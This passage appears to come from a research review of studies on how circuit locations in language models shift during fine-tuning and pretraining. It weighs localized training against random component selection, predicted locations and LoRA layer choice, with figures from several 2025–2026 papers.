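Predictions based on a location may also fail because training moves the location. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, repeatedly searched for circuits while fine-tuning Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. For each connection $e$ between components, they measured its effect $I(e)$ on the output by patching it. They then added up the changes between the original weights $\theta$ and the updated weights $\theta'$:

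$$\text{circuit distance} = \sum_{e} \left| I_{\theta}(e) - I_{\theta'}(e) \right|$$

A connection whose effect falls from 0.8 to 0.2 adds 0.6 to the total, before the researchers adjust for differences in scale between tasks. The circuits changed in every task, even when the model already answered all the training questions correctly at the start. They generally changed more when the model still had a lot to learn.

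Attention connections changed more than MLP connections. The researchers associate attention with skills, such as continuing a repeated pattern, and MLP blocks with factual knowledge. In Mistral-7B, the circuits for two skill tasks changed about a third more in attention and four-fifths more in the MLP blocks than the circuits for two factual tasks. The study doesn't report how much the circuits differ between two searches of the same unchanged model, so some of the apparent change could be noise in the search.

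A task can still use some of the same components after its circuit changes. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) reports that, on three mathematical tasks, fine-tuning changed the connections in a circuit two to three times as much as the components. A list of components could therefore stay useful for longer than a map of the connections between them.

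Locations also move during pretraining. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports that Pythia-1B first relied mainly on an attention head in layer 15 to make verbs agree with their subjects in number, and later on one in layer 13. Jin and colleagues found that the best edit site can shift too. A LoRA at layer 12 extended reliable chains to only 8.2 lines in a partly trained OLMo-3-7B, compared with 21.5 in the finished model.

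### Located components against random ones

Chen and colleagues tested whether locations found before fine-tuning can guide it. They located 800 components (here, individual weight matrices), trained only those, and compared the result with training everything and with training 800 random components that had the same balance of attention and MLP. On arithmetic, both restricted versions did better than training everything, but the located components had no clear advantage over the random ones. With 500 to 4,000 trainable components, accuracy was 71% to 76% for located sets and 72% to 75% for random sets. The benefit seems to have come from training fewer components, not from which ones were chosen. The same could be true of the confined edit to Qwen.

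The researchers argue that localization seems to work in studies of factual editing and unlearning because knowledge in MLP blocks moves less. Their direct evidence is weak. When they trained a model to forget hazardous biology, it got 73.6% of the questions wrong after training located components and 71.6% after training random ones. When they trained it to forget how to continue repeated patterns, the figures were 95.5% and 95.2%. The difference is in the direction they predicted, but the advantage for biology is only two percentage points.

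In a more informative test, the researchers fine-tuned the whole model, located the circuit in the result, then went back to the original model and trained only those components. This gave clearly better results on arithmetic than using the original locations. The method is impractical because it requires fine-tuning the whole model first, but the result supports the idea that the original locations were out of date.

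Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, tried to predict the future locations cheaply. They trained the model briefly on 1% of the data, with 1% of the usual learning rate, to find the direction $\Delta$ in which its weights begin to move. If $A(\theta)$ is a component's attribution-patching score, they estimated its score after full training as

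$$A(\theta_{\text{final}}) \approx A(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\nabla A(\theta) + \nabla A(\theta + K\Delta)\right] \cdot K\Delta$$

The formula averages the rates at which the score changes at the start and at the estimated end of training, then multiplies by the distance travelled. $K$ sets how far to extrapolate, and the researchers averaged the results over ten values of $K$. They then used the scores either to choose 20% of Mistral-7B's weights for training or to give some weight matrices larger LoRA updates than others. The table shows accuracy on arithmetic.

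| How they chose what to train | Individual weights | LoRA on weight matrices |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, no localization | 15.7% | 71.8% |
| At random | 43.8% | 76.4% |
| Located before training | 55.8% | 83.5% |
| Located after the brief trial | 87.2% | 99.6% |
| Predicted location | 98.8% | 100.0% |

Unlike in the earlier study, the original locations did better than random ones on arithmetic, but updating them after a brief trial helped much more. On logic and language tasks, the differences were generally smaller, and the original locations sometimes did no better than random ones. Training every weight scored very low, which suggests that the training settings did not suit it. The table is therefore better evidence for the value of updating a location than for the value of localization over ordinary fine-tuning. All the tasks had short answers, and none involved refusal.

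Research on choosing layers for LoRA is also divided. Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, ablated each layer of the original model and trained those whose removal most changed its predictions. On reasoning tasks, training about 30% of the layers improved average accuracy by 1.2 to 2.2 percentage points over all-layer LoRA in four smaller models and roughly matched it in two larger ones. The paper compared the chosen layers with random ones on a different measure, perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text poorly. Training 12 of 36 layers gave 25% lower perplexity with the chosen layers than with random ones (about 12.3 versus 16.4, calculated from the published gap). Training every layer gave 5.75, so in that test, choosing the right layers mattered much less than training enough of them.

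*Beyond Static Snapshots* (2026) found no benefit from using probes to choose layers in Qwen2.5-3B. The model's accuracy on a scheduling task was 39.8% with the chosen layers and 40.7% with random ones. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) chose the layers that had changed most in earlier fine-tuning. These did better than random layers in five of six comparisons on the Mamba model, but results on BERT were mixed. Spreading the same number of trainable parameters across all layers usually worked better than using either the chosen layers or random ones.

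None of these studies tracked the components behind refusal while a model was being trained to fix a jailbreak. Earlier work found important parts of refusal in both attention heads and MLP neurons, so the contrast between skills and knowledge does not clearly predict how far these components would move. Locating them again after a short trial of the planned fix would show whether the original location was still a reasonable place to train.
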